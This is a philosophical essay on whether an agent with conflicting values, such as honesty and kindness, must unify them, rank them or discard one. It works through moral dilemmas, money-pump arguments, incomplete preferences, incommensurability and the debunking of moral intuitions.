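# Conflicting values: whether a coherent agent must derive them from a deeper one, and what it costs to discard one

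## What it means for two values to be inconsistent

Most people care about more than one thing for its own sake, such as honesty and kindness. Philosophers call these things values, and say that two values conflict when they favour options that nobody can take together. The subject dates back to the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates answers that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* treats the case as a conflict between repaying debts and protecting people from harm, and an easy one, since protection from harm clearly comes first. Other conflicts are harder. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross built very different moral theories, but all assumed that an adequate theory would never leave a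 person doing wrong whatever she did. Philosophers began to challenge that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

An agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) whose values conflict may conclude that those values need fixing. The agent might drop one of them, give it less weight, or look for a deeper value that explains both. Whether the agent has to do any of this depends on what is wrong with the values. People usually call the problem inconsistency, but they use that word for at least four different conditions.

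Nora values honesty and kindness. Her friend Paul has spent six years writing a novel, and he asks her whether it is any good. She has read it and thinks it is bad. The truth will hurt him, praise would be a lie, and he knows her well enough to take an evasive answer as a no. So she cannot both tell him what she thinks and spare him the pain.

### Four conditions under one name

Suppose Nora holds two principles, where a principle is a general statement of what a value requires. One is that lying is always wrong, and the other is that it is never wrong to say what will spare a friend pain. Applied to Paul's question, the first implies that false praise is wrong and the second implies that it is not. The principles are therefore logically inconsistent, and Nora cannot resolve the conflict by weighing them, because neither allows exceptions. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives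 a similar example with higher stakes. Someone accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. She can revise the principle or the judgement, but she cannot consistently keep both as they are.

Most people who value honesty and kindness don't hold such rigid principles. They see honesty as a reason to tell Paul the truth and his pain as a reason not to. Each is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts for an option and still counts when a stronger reason outweighs it. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Nair describes a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on her way sees someone drowning in a lake. She has an obligation to keep her promise and an obligation to help, in the weak sense that Ross called "prima facie", and overall she ought to save the drowning person. These obligations don't contradict each other, just as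 a renter's wish for a low rent doesn't contradict her wish for a short journey to work, even when the cheap flat is far away.

Another kind of inconsistency appears only when an agent ranks three or more options. For example, Nora could give her full verdict, a softened version of it, or praise. She prefers the kinder of two answers when they differ only a little in honesty, and the more honest one when they differ a lot. Each half of that rule sounds sensible, but together they make her prefer the softened version to the full verdict, praise to the softened version, and the full verdict to praise. Circular preferences like these can lead an agent to pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with.

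Values can also be too vague to yield a verdict. If Paul plans to give up his job and write full time, kindness could mean sparing him a bad evening or sparing him several bad years. Honesty may or may not allow Nora to praise the two good chapters and stop there. Until she settles what she means by "kindness" and "honesty", it is unclear whether her values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Thomas Hill's term "gaps" for the corresponding defect in a moral theory, where the theory has no way, even in principle, of determining what someone should do in a given situation. Making a vague value precise can reveal a conflict or make an apparent one disappear.

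Only a clash between exceptionless principles is a contradiction without further argument. The other conditions may still be faults, since coherence usually means more than consistency. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) lists three requirements for a coherent moral theory, one of which is that its principles be consistent, and holds that the theory should cover its subject without gaps or inconsistencies.

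### From a conflict to a contradiction

Many moral theorists have thought that a conflict of duties is a logical fault. Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, names Ross and R. M. Hare among them. Ross holds that at most one of two conflicting duties can be a person's actual duty, while Hare thinks we must revise at least one of the principles behind the conflict.

Suppose that Nora ought to tell Paul the truth and also ought not to tell him. These two claims do not contradict each other. The contradictory of "Nora ought to tell him" is "it is not the case that Nora ought to tell him", which is a different claim from "Nora ought not to tell him". Deriving a contradiction requires further assumptions about how "ought" works, and the best-known derivation adds two. Let A stand for telling Paul the truth and B for sparing him the pain.

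1. Nora ought to do A.
2. Nora ought to do B.
3. Nora cannot do both A and B.
4. If an agent ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. (Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.)
5. If an agent ought to do something, she can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
6. So Nora ought to do both A and B, from lines 1, 2 and 4.
7. So Nora can do both A and B, from lines 5 and 6. This contradicts line 3.

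There are reasons to accept both added premises. Nair supports agglomeration with the case of Smith, who by law ought to fight in the army or do alternative public service, and whose pacifist religion makes it the case that he ought not to fight. Everyone concludes that Smith ought to do the public service, and reaching that conclusion requires combining the two oughts before drawing anything from them. The support for line 5 comes from advice. Telling Joan that she ought to draw a square circle would be bad advice, and the principle explains why, since the advice is certain to be false.

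Line 3 is a fact about the case, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction must reject line 1 or 2, line 4, or line 5. Opponents of moral dilemmas deny that lines 1 and 2 are both true. They grant that Nora has a reason for each act but deny that she has two obligations once all the reasons are considered. Only line 1 holds if honesty matters more here, and only line 2 if kindness does. If neither outweighs the other, then on this view she ought to do A or B, and doing either one is enough. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defends this "disjunctive" reading, which lets him accept that some conflicts are insoluble while denying that they are dilemmas.

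Defenders of dilemmas keep both obligations and give up a principle. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg treated dilemmas as counterexamples to line 5, so on their view Nora can be obligated to do what she cannot do. Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected line 4 instead. On their view, Nora ought to tell Paul the truth and she ought to spare him, but she has no obligation to do both together.

Giving up line 5 alone helps less than it seems to. Nair adds the principle that if something ought to be so, whatever follows from it ought to be so too. Agglomeration still implies that Nora ought to do A and B together, which is impossible. In standard logic everything follows from an impossibility, so she ought to burn the manuscript and do everything else as well. Logicians call this an explosion of obligations, which Nair considers perhaps less bad than a contradiction but still unacceptable.

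Rejecting agglomeration does not remove the contradiction either, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another derivation that doesn't use it. This derivation assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that an agent who ought to do something ought also to do whatever it requires. Sparing Paul requires not telling him the truth, so if Nora ought to spare him, she ought not to tell him. But she also ought to tell him, so telling him is both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply by denying the second assumption. Few want to deny the first, and Lemmon remarked that without it a logic of obligation has nothing left but truisms and paradoxes. According to the encyclopedia entry, these two assumptions are harder to deny than "ought implies can" and agglomeration, although most of the debate has been about "ought implies can" and agglomeration.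 The entry also argues that defenders of dilemmas need independent reasons to doubt whichever principle they reject, because if their only reason is that dilemmas refute it, the two sides are at a standoff.

Nora can take any of these ways out and still care about both honesty and kindness, since neither derivation requires her to stop. At most, she might have to give up the claim that both bind her on every occasion, all things considered. If she treats them as pro tanto reasons, the argument fails, because having a reason to do A and a reason to do B does not give her a reason to do both when doing both is impossible.

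### Marcus's test for rules

In a 1980 paper, the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus held that an agent can face a real dilemma, with two obligations she cannot both meet, even when the rules behind them are consistent. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, quotes her definition of consistency. Just as logicians call a set of sentences consistent if all of them could be true together, Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable in all ...", and inconsistent only if there is no such world.

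Nora's rules pass the test easily. In a world where her friends write only good novels, or where bad novelists enjoy hearing the truth, she could always be both honest and kind, provided nothing else there set honesty against kindness. In the actual world, Paul's manuscript and temperament stop her from following both rules, and neither is part of the rules. Similarly, in McConnell's own illustration, an accident causes the clash between a promise to meet a student and a duty to help the victim. An example from Williams supplies a pair of rules that fails the test. A man's principles forbid every blood sport as such and also require foxhunting as such, so no change in the facts would let him do as he thinks he should.

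Williams had drawn much the same line fifteen years earlier for beliefs and desires. A lazy, thirsty man wants to stay in his chair and wants a drink that is in another room. He could have both if someone brought him the drink, so "it is the world, not logic" that stands in his way. When a person discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true, at least one of them tends to weaken, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. Neither of two desires weakens when she discovers that she cannot satisfy both. Williams thought moral convictions are like desires in this respect. Nora may wish that Paul had never asked, but she does not look for a mistaken value to discard, and after choosing she may still feel that she owes him something because of the value she did not follow. If Williams is right, a conflict between values is not evidence against either of them in the way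 that a conflict between beliefs is evidence against one of the beliefs.

Marcus's reply does not block the derivations. Someone who accepts it and also accepts that Nora is under both obligations must still reject one of the principles about "ought". McConnell likewise says that theories that generate dilemmas need not be inconsistent, though they may conflict with fundamental principles of the logic of obligation. Marcus's test is also very easy to pass. McConnell describes a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court when her client commits perjury. The two duties are consistent, since there are possible worlds in which clients never lie under oath, but the attorney still lacks guidance. McConnell suspects that Kant, Mill and Ross were really worried about guidance when they worried about consistency. This seems right, so the complaint against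 Nora's values should be that they may give her no guidance about what to say to Paul, even though they are consistent.

### Three repairs, and leaving the conflict alone

An agent who wants that guidance can change her values in three ways. The first is to discard one of the two, which means no longer treating it as a reason at all. If Nora discards honesty, the fact that her praise is false no longer counts against giving it, tonight or at any other time, even when kindness is not at stake.

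She can de-emphasise one of them, say honesty, and still treat it as a reason wherever it applies. She can give it less weight, so that more honesty must be at stake to outweigh a given amount of pain. She can rank it below kindness, so that it decides only when kindness favours neither option. Or she can narrow its scope, so that it applies to her testimony in court and her tax return but not to her remarks on a friend's novel.

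Or she can generalise by adopting a deeper value from which honesty and kindness both follow as special cases. That value might be concern for how Paul's life goes as a whole. On this view, truth matters because he needs it to plan, and gentleness matters because pain makes his life worse. The deeper value is supposed to settle the cases in which the two clash. *Value systematization*, an essay on how the values of AI systems might become coherent, describes an agent that makes this repair by learning to represent its earlier values as examples of simpler and broader ones.

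A person can also leave the conflict as it is, which is what most people do most of the time. Nora keeps both values and decides what to say to Paul when he asks, without adopting a rule for the next friend with a manuscript. This differs from de-emphasising honesty, though the two are easily confused. If she spares Paul tonight because his pain seems to her to matter more in this case, honesty still has the same weight, rank and scope for her afterwards.

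Does coherence require an agent to repair a conflict between her values, and if so, must she find a deeper value, or could she discard or de-emphasise one instead? Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that utilitarianism, which tells each person to aim at everyone's good, and rational egoism, which tells her to aim at her own, were each coherent. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* recounts that he nevertheless regarded the lack of a higher principle covering both as "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in practical reason. By Marcus's test there is no contradiction, since one could follow both in a world where each person's good always coincided with everyone's good. Sidgwick must therefore have been asking for more than consistency.

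A single deeper value may not prevent conflict. Greenspan (1983), summarising Marcus, describes a doctor with two patients who need his attention equally. He ought to save each but cannot save both. The conflict comes from applying one value to two people, so he has no second value to discard, de-emphasise or explain.

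## What coherence requires of an agent with several values

Sidgwick wanted a set of values to be more than consistent. The usual argument for a stricter requirement is that an agent who doesn't meet it will lose something she cares about. Philosophers and economists put such arguments in terms of preferences because an agent acts on her values by preferring some options to others.

### A cycle and its price

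Marta has three job offers, A, B and C, and she cares about pay, interesting work and free time. Here is how the jobs compare on each.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interesting work | B | C | A |
| Free time | C | A | B |

Marta compares jobs two at a time and prefers the one that more of her three values favour. Pay and free time favour A over B. Pay and interesting work favour B over C. Interesting work and free time favour C over A. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

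Suppose Marta has accepted job A and will pay $100 each time she swaps to a job she prefers. A recruiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She takes all three offers and ends up with A again, having paid $300. She still prefers C to A, so the recruiter can start over and collect another $300.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean in 1955 who runs one on a new professor. The dean has contracts for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the grander title when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and so makes $60 each time the professor goes through all three. Nora's ranking of the full verdict, the softened version and praise is circular in the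 same way.

The pump fails if Marta knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. She would swap B for A at the end, so taking B means finishing with A and having paid 3. She prefers to stop at C, having paid 1 for a job she likes better than A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a different sequence of offers defeats even an agent who looks ahead. In one such sequence, used by Gustafsson, the recruiter first asks Marta for 1 to go away. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C for A. She would accept C at the last step, so at the middle step she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A less 1. If she prefers A to B by enough to pay 1 for it, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing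 every offer.

Marta might also say that an option can change depending on what she compares it with. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences don't form a cycle, because staying at home makes him a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering, so it is a different option for him in each comparison. Gustafsson limits this defence to differences that it is rational to care about, since otherwise any series of choices would count as coherent. The defence doesn't help Marta, because job A has the same pay, interest and hours whatever she compares it with.

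Few people meet such a recruiter, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Even without a recruiter, if Marta is offered all three jobs at once, she will prefer another job to whichever one she picks.

The trouble arises because she counts a value that slightly favours a job as much as one that strongly favours it. Suppose she instead gives each job 3 points for coming first on a value, 2 for second and 1 for third, then multiplies the points by 5 for pay, 3 for interesting work and 2 for free time. A scores 15 + 3 + 4 = 22, B scores 10 + 9 + 2 = 21, and C scores 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, so she keeps A and turns the recruiter away. She still has three values, none derived from another. Different weights, perhaps based on her judgements about particular jobs, could put B or C first and would stop the money pump equally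 well.

Discarding a value is a less reliable fix. Suppose Marta stops caring about free time but still counts how many values favor each option. Her two remaining values both favor B over C, but they favor different options in the other two pairs. If she treats an even split as a tie, she must say that A is exactly as good as B and exactly as good as C, even though B is better than C.

### Ten million for one life

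An agent can waste what it values even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a government agency spends 10 million on a road scheme that will save one life, and turns down five proposals from its clinics that would each save one life for 2 million. It could have saved five lives with the same money.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) defines one strategy as dominating another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. By this definition, funding the clinics dominates funding the road, since it saves four more lives and costs the same.

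The agency can avoid the waste by setting a maximum price it will pay to save a life. At 1 million it refuses both kinds of project, at 5 million it funds the clinics but not the road, and at 12 million it funds both, as far as its budget allows. No maximum would lead it to pay 10 million per life for the road but refuse to pay 2 million per life for the clinics. Coherence therefore requires the agency's decisions to be consistent with a single maximum, but leaves open how much a life is worth.

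The agency could answer that it built the roads and owes more to the people who die on them. If it does care about that, the road scheme is better in one respect and the clinics no longer dominate it. But it must then pay the same premium on its other road schemes, or the waste will reappear there. As with Marta's jobs, an agent that invents a new point of comparison for every awkward choice can excuse any choice.

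An agency with a stable price for saving a life still cares both about saving people and about whatever else its budget could buy. The price records how much of one it will give up for the other, without turning lives and money into amounts of some third thing.

### What a utility function describes

People sometimes argue that a coherent agent has a single value after all, called utility. They rely on representation theorems, the best known of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among options, including gambles, and it has four axioms:

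- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X (with Z otherwise) to an equal chance of Y (with Z otherwise).
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for her, and some other gamble between them is worse.

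Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Once Marta has her weights, we can find her utility function. We assign a utility of 1 to her best job, A, and 0 to her worst, C. We then ask how likely A would have to be, in a gamble between A and C, for her to find the gamble exactly as good as B. If she judges gambles by their average score, she will say 80 per cent, because B's score of 21 lies four-fifths of the way from C's 17 to A's 22. So B has a utility of 0.8. That number summarises what she would choose. She doesn't value utility in addition to pay, interesting work and free time.

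Someone who cared only about pleasure might rank the same jobs and gambles identically and have the same function, so the function can't show how many values an agent has. The function also can't serve as a deeper value that settles conflicts between honesty and kindness, because the theorem applies only to an agent who already has a preference in every such case.

The theorem also does not show that an agent who violates its axioms will lose anything. Thornley points out that it does not mention dominated strategies, and neither do the representation theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominance, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley was answering authors on AI safety who had cited such theorems to show that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies, but his point holds for any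 agent. To show that an agent who violates an axiom will lose something, one needs a money-pump argument for that axiom, and one can reject the premises of such arguments.

Those arguments are stronger for some of the four axioms than for others. Gustafsson's example of a failure of continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for the second. An agent who puts one value strictly above another, so that, for example, no amount of kindness justifies the slightest risk of a lie, fails the axiom in the same way. Gustafsson admits he has no true money pump against such an agent. He shows only that she would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk.

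### Whether an agent has to rank every pair

Completeness is the axiom that matters most to someone with conflicting values, because she may have no ranking where they conflict. Suppose Nora has no preference between telling Paul the truth about his novel and sparing him. If she is exactly indifferent, any slight improvement to one option would decide the matter, so she would tell him if the truth would hurt a little less. If she would still have no preference after that change, she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

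Someone who picks arbitrarily chooses without ranking the options. This is a problem for the common defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports as the claim that people do make choices in the end. Nora will say something to Paul, and an observer could infer a preference from it even if she picked her answer arbitrarily. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) mentions the distinction between revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, and psychological preferences, which are a state of mind. It is natural to think that psychological preferences have gaps. Several founders of decision theory also doubted the axiom, and *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler as arguing that rationality doesn't require it.

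Marta could also escape her cycle by leaving gaps in her preferences, preferring one job to another only when all three of her values favour it. Her values never agree about A, B and C, so she would have no preferences among the three, and no recruiter could sell her a swap to a job she prefers. Theorists can describe such an agent with a set of utility functions. She prefers X to Y when X has the higher utility on every function in the set. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau proved a result of this kind by dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms and showing that the agent's preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

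Other money pumps exploit gaps in preferences. Owen has the egg and a dealer has his album. Owen has no preference between them, and a dollar or two either way doesn't change that. The dealer offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Owen could accept both offers and end up with his own egg and a dollar less. But his preferences don't require him to, and he can avoid the loss by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. When Owen gave up the egg, he turned down having the egg and all his money. Having the egg and a dollar less is worse than that, so he keeps the album.

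If Owen's preferences are transitive and he can see which offers are coming, the rule never makes him act against a preference. Suppose he has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. The rule tells him to take Z, which would go against his preferences only if he preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so both options he could get by turning down X would be worse than X. He would have foreseen this and would not have turned X down.

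Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force the loss. The dealer makes Owen up to four offers, and each one that Owen accepts ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1. (If Owen refuses this, he keeps the egg for nothing.)

Gustafsson reasons backward from the fourth offer, where Owen has no preference and so might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave him worse off, with the album less a dollar, and couldn't leave him with anything he prefers to the album. So he should accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again he might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave him with the egg less $2, and couldn't leave him with anything he prefers to the egg less $1. So he should pay the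 dollar at the start to keep an egg he already owns.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. By the fourth offer Owen has turned down the album, so he won't take the album less a dollar. He keeps the egg, so it was safe to refuse the earlier offers. Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. By the fourth offer Owen can no longer get the album without the charge, and basing his choice on that lost option would be honouring a sunk cost. So taking the album less a dollar wouldn't be irrational, and Owen has to guard against it from the start. Gustafsson thinks this holds even if Owen is certain that he will follow his rule.

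That is hard to accept, because if Owen knows he will keep the egg, the dollar buys him nothing. Gustafsson may be right that nothing obliges Owen to follow the rule, but he can follow it, and he loses nothing as long as he does. Marta has no such rule. To keep A when the recruiter demands money to go away, she would have to refuse C at the last step even though she prefers it. Gustafsson's argument against cycles also doesn't assume completeness, though Thornley notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity do. So one can accept that cycles are irrational and still doubt that gaps are.

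Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this defence of gaps into a set of proofs. He requires an agent to be unexploitable, meaning that her preferences never force her into a sure loss, and opportunistic, meaning that she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even where her preferences would allow it. His rule lets the agent choose any plan that is acceptable to her now, unless it was worse at an earlier stage than another plan that is also acceptable now. Petersen proves that an agent who reasons backwards with this rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic, even when she is uncertain what will happen, provided that her preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

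One worry is that such an agent closes her gaps without meaning to. Each option she turns down limits what she may choose later, and after enough choices she might behave exactly as if she had ranked everything. Petersen answers with a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way at the start. He also proves that when the agent meets choices she hadn't foreseen, there are limits on how far the gaps can close, and that none close if those choices bring no new options. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves the closing of the gaps to the first step. The objection matters a good deal for Petersen, who wanted to support Thornley's proposal for AI systems that rely on such gaps to stay willing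 to shut down. It matters less to Nora, who would keep honesty and kindness as separate values even if all her gaps closed.

### Values that resist precise ranking

Some gaps may exist only because Nora hasn't had time to compare the options or knows too little about Paul. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that other gaps reflect the values themselves. He called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. One of his examples is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose neither is better. If they were equally good, a small rise in the lawyer's pay would make the legal career better. It doesn't seem to, so they weren't equally good. Raz thought that reason may not determine which of two eligible careers a person should prefer, and that she then makes no mistake whichever she picks.

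Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses the same small-improvement test but denies that such options are incomparable. She says they are "on a par", which she counts as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She supports this with a second argument, which she calls the chaining argument. Applied to her example of careers in accounting and skydiving, it starts with a skydiving career so miserable that the accounting career is plainly better. The skydiving career is then improved in small steps. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect can't turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, so they remain comparable at every step, including the stage where neither is better and they aren't equal. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* she also denies that in these hard cases one of the three familiar relations holds and we just don't know which.

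Raz and Chang both reject the three-way choice that completeness imposes, at least if preferences are to follow what is better. On Chang's view, Nora may have successfully compared truth and kindness and found them on a par. On Raz's view, the comparison gives her no answer, but she may still decide. On either view, her lack of a precise ranking is not a sign that she has overlooked a deeper value. (Whether a vague value needs a deeper one to define it is a separate matter.) *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) likewise concludes that the small-improvement argument need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

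Gaps in an agent's ranking of options do cause a problem when it compares gambles. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears start from negative dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Their reasoning applies to Ana and her brother Ben, for each of whom a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist are incomparable. A coin toss will settle their careers in one of two ways.

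| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same careers | Both become clarinettists | Both become lawyers |
| Different careers | Ana a slightly better-paid clarinettist, Ben a lawyer | Ana a lawyer, Ben a clarinettist |

The bottom gamble, in which the siblings have different careers, looks better. Ben's chances are the same in both gambles, and so are Ana's, except that she earns a little more if she becomes a clarinettist. But each outcome in the bottom row differs from each outcome in the top row by giving one sibling the other career, and if the careers are incomparable, so are those outcomes. Negative dominance then implies that the bottom gamble isn't better. Lederman had found a parallel clash for preferences, in which independence and negative dominance can't both hold once an agent has preference gaps over a rich enough range of options.

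So anyone who believes in incomparable careers has to give something up, and negative dominance seems the easiest to drop. Different careers give the siblings more between them on average, however one weighs the two careers, because Ana's extra pay is the only thing that doesn't cancel out. That is a reasonable ground for calling the gamble better, even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the other gamble. Those who would rather keep the principle can rank the careers instead, without finding a value that explains the ranking.

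### What "must" can mean

Nora can't violate any of these requirements just by deciding what to tell Paul on one evening, because they concern how preferences or choices fit together. A single clash between honesty and kindness therefore gives her no reason of coherence to revise her commitment to either.

As long as Marta chooses by counting, she has to change something to avoid paying for a job she already has. Coherence doesn't determine what she should change. Reversing her preference for C over A gives the order that pay alone supports, reversing A over B gives the order for interesting work, and reversing B over C gives the order for free time. None of these orders contains a cycle. Similarly, the agency may either give up the road scheme or fund the clinics as well.

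Whether Nora must also be able to rank any two options is still in dispute. If Gustafsson is right that she must, the demand is modest, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. He likens the agent to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum someone enters. A fixed pair of weights for honesty and kindness would let Nora rank any two options in this way.

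Weights would also have made Sidgwick coherent. He could have counted his own good at ten times a stranger's and applied that rate everywhere, and no dean or recruiter could have exploited him for money. He would surely have asked why the rate should be ten and not five. The need to avoid money pumps cannot justify either rate over the other, because an agent who applies either one consistently is equally safe from them.

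## Discarding one value, and what is lost

Discarding a value ends every conflict it was part of. If Sidgwick had found that either his own good or a stranger's gave him no reason to act, he would not have needed a way to weigh one against the other. Discarding a value is the right solution if the value was a mistake all along. People usually argue that a value is a mistake by saying that it depends on a false belief or that its origin gives no reason to trust it.

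### When a value is a mistake

Rosa won't eat mussels because she thinks they suffer in the pot. A biologist persuades her that they can't feel anything, so she starts ordering them. She cares about suffering as much as before, so she hasn't discarded a value. Most factual corrections likewise change what a value applies to. A value has to be discarded only if the correction leaves it with nothing to apply to. For example, *Value systematization* says it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. Even then, a former believer who gave to the poor because God commanded it may find that she cares about them anyway.

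Arguments from origin are harder to assess. Peter Singer gave a well-known one in 2005. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you are on a footbridge next to a very large stranger, and you can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Most people say you should throw the switch but shouldn't push the stranger. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers, for instance that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But most people would also send the trolley round a loop where a large man's body would stop it, and that uses him as a means too.

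Singer drew on brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. When people considered harming someone in a direct, physical way, areas associated with emotion were more active, and the few who approved of such harm took longer to answer. Singer thought that because our ancestors lived in small groups, where all violence happened at close range, we inherited a strong aversion to pushing people but none to throwing switches. He argued that whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago makes no moral difference. He therefore thought we should set the aversion aside and push the stranger, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

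Singer accepted that facts about evolution don't establish what is right. His argument also needs the premise that the aversion to pushing responds to something morally irrelevant, and Selim Berker replied that nobody has shown this. No reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether a killer uses his bare hands, but those who refuse to push deny that they are responding to this. Greene first proposed that they respond to direct harm. Suppose you could save the five by pushing the wheeled platform they are on out of the trolley's way, although it would then roll downhill and crush a bystander. That meets Greene's criteria for direct harm, yet Berker expects most people to approve of it. Greene conceded that the criteria didn't work. In a later study by Greene's group, people who weren't sure that pushing would save the five were more likely to condemn it, which may explain part of the pattern.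 The judgement that five deaths are worse than one presumably has an evolutionary history too.

Greene answered Berker in a set of notes and took up the wider issue in a 2014 article on why cognitive science matters for ethics. Berker seems right that the scans alone can't show which moral reactions to distrust, because somebody still has to judge which features of a case are relevant. But a more modest version of Singer's argument survives. If Nora learned that one of her moral reactions depended on something she considers irrelevant, she would have good reason to distrust it. She would lose only her verdict on the footbridge case, though, and her objection to killing people would still have plenty of other support. To discard a whole value on these grounds, she would have to show that all her verdicts involving that value come from the suspect source.

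Learning where a belief comes from can also strengthen it. We trust our eyes more because we know how they work, and the philosopher Norman Daniels speculated that a similar account might one day vindicate our moral judgements. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, points out that nobody has yet supplied that account, and so far sees no reason to favour a vindicating account over a debunking one, or the reverse. Anyone who is similarly undecided has a reason to keep giving some weight to a value they doubt.

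### Five conflicts and forty gaps

Nora has no evidence that kindness is a mistake, but she might want to drop it to end its conflict with honesty. Suppose she faces 100 situations in which honesty, kindness or both give her a reason to act.

| | Situations | Guidance from both values | Guidance from honesty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only honesty gives a reason | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only kindness gives a reason | 40 | 40 | 0 |
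| Both favour the same act | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| They favour different acts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 60 |

Dropping kindness removes all five conflicts but leaves Nora without guidance in 40 situations. For example, she could eat lunch with a colleague whose father has died, or eat at her desk. Neither choice involves a lie, so honesty gives her no reason to keep him company. She also loses one of her two reasons for acting in the 15 situations where the values agreed. She still does the same thing, but if she comes to doubt that honesty applies, she has no other reason to do it.

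If a conflict is as bad as a gap, she has replaced five problems with forty. She breaks even only if a conflict is eight times as bad. That could be true, since the five conflicts might concern a friend's career and the forty gaps might concern lunch. Even then, she would do better to keep both values and follow honesty whenever they clash, because she would get every verdict that honesty alone would give her, plus the forty from kindness.

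This holds whatever the numbers are. A rule that one value always prevails in a clash removes as many conflicts as discarding the other would, and it still lets the other guide choices where the first has no bearing. So the wish to avoid conflict can't justify discarding a value. To discard kindness, Nora would need some reason to think it is also a bad guide where honesty has no bearing, and a clash with honesty over Paul's novel is no evidence of that.

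### Which commitment should give way

Sometimes an agent can't keep everything she accepts, as with Nora's two exceptionless principles about lying and sparing pain. The theory of belief revision deals with the corresponding problem for beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave it its standard formal treatment in the 1980s. One of its main ideas is minimal change, giving up no more than consistency requires. Another is entrenchment, the idea that some beliefs are a greater loss than others and that the less entrenched ones should be given up first.

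Both ideas apply in Fanselow's example of a man who weighed 200 pounds last week, believes he has kept to a diet since then, and concludes that he now weighs less. His reliable scale reads 205. He could restore consistency by denying that 205 is more than 200, or by deciding never to trust his eyes again. He would do better to doubt that he kept to the diet, because very few of his other beliefs depend on it.

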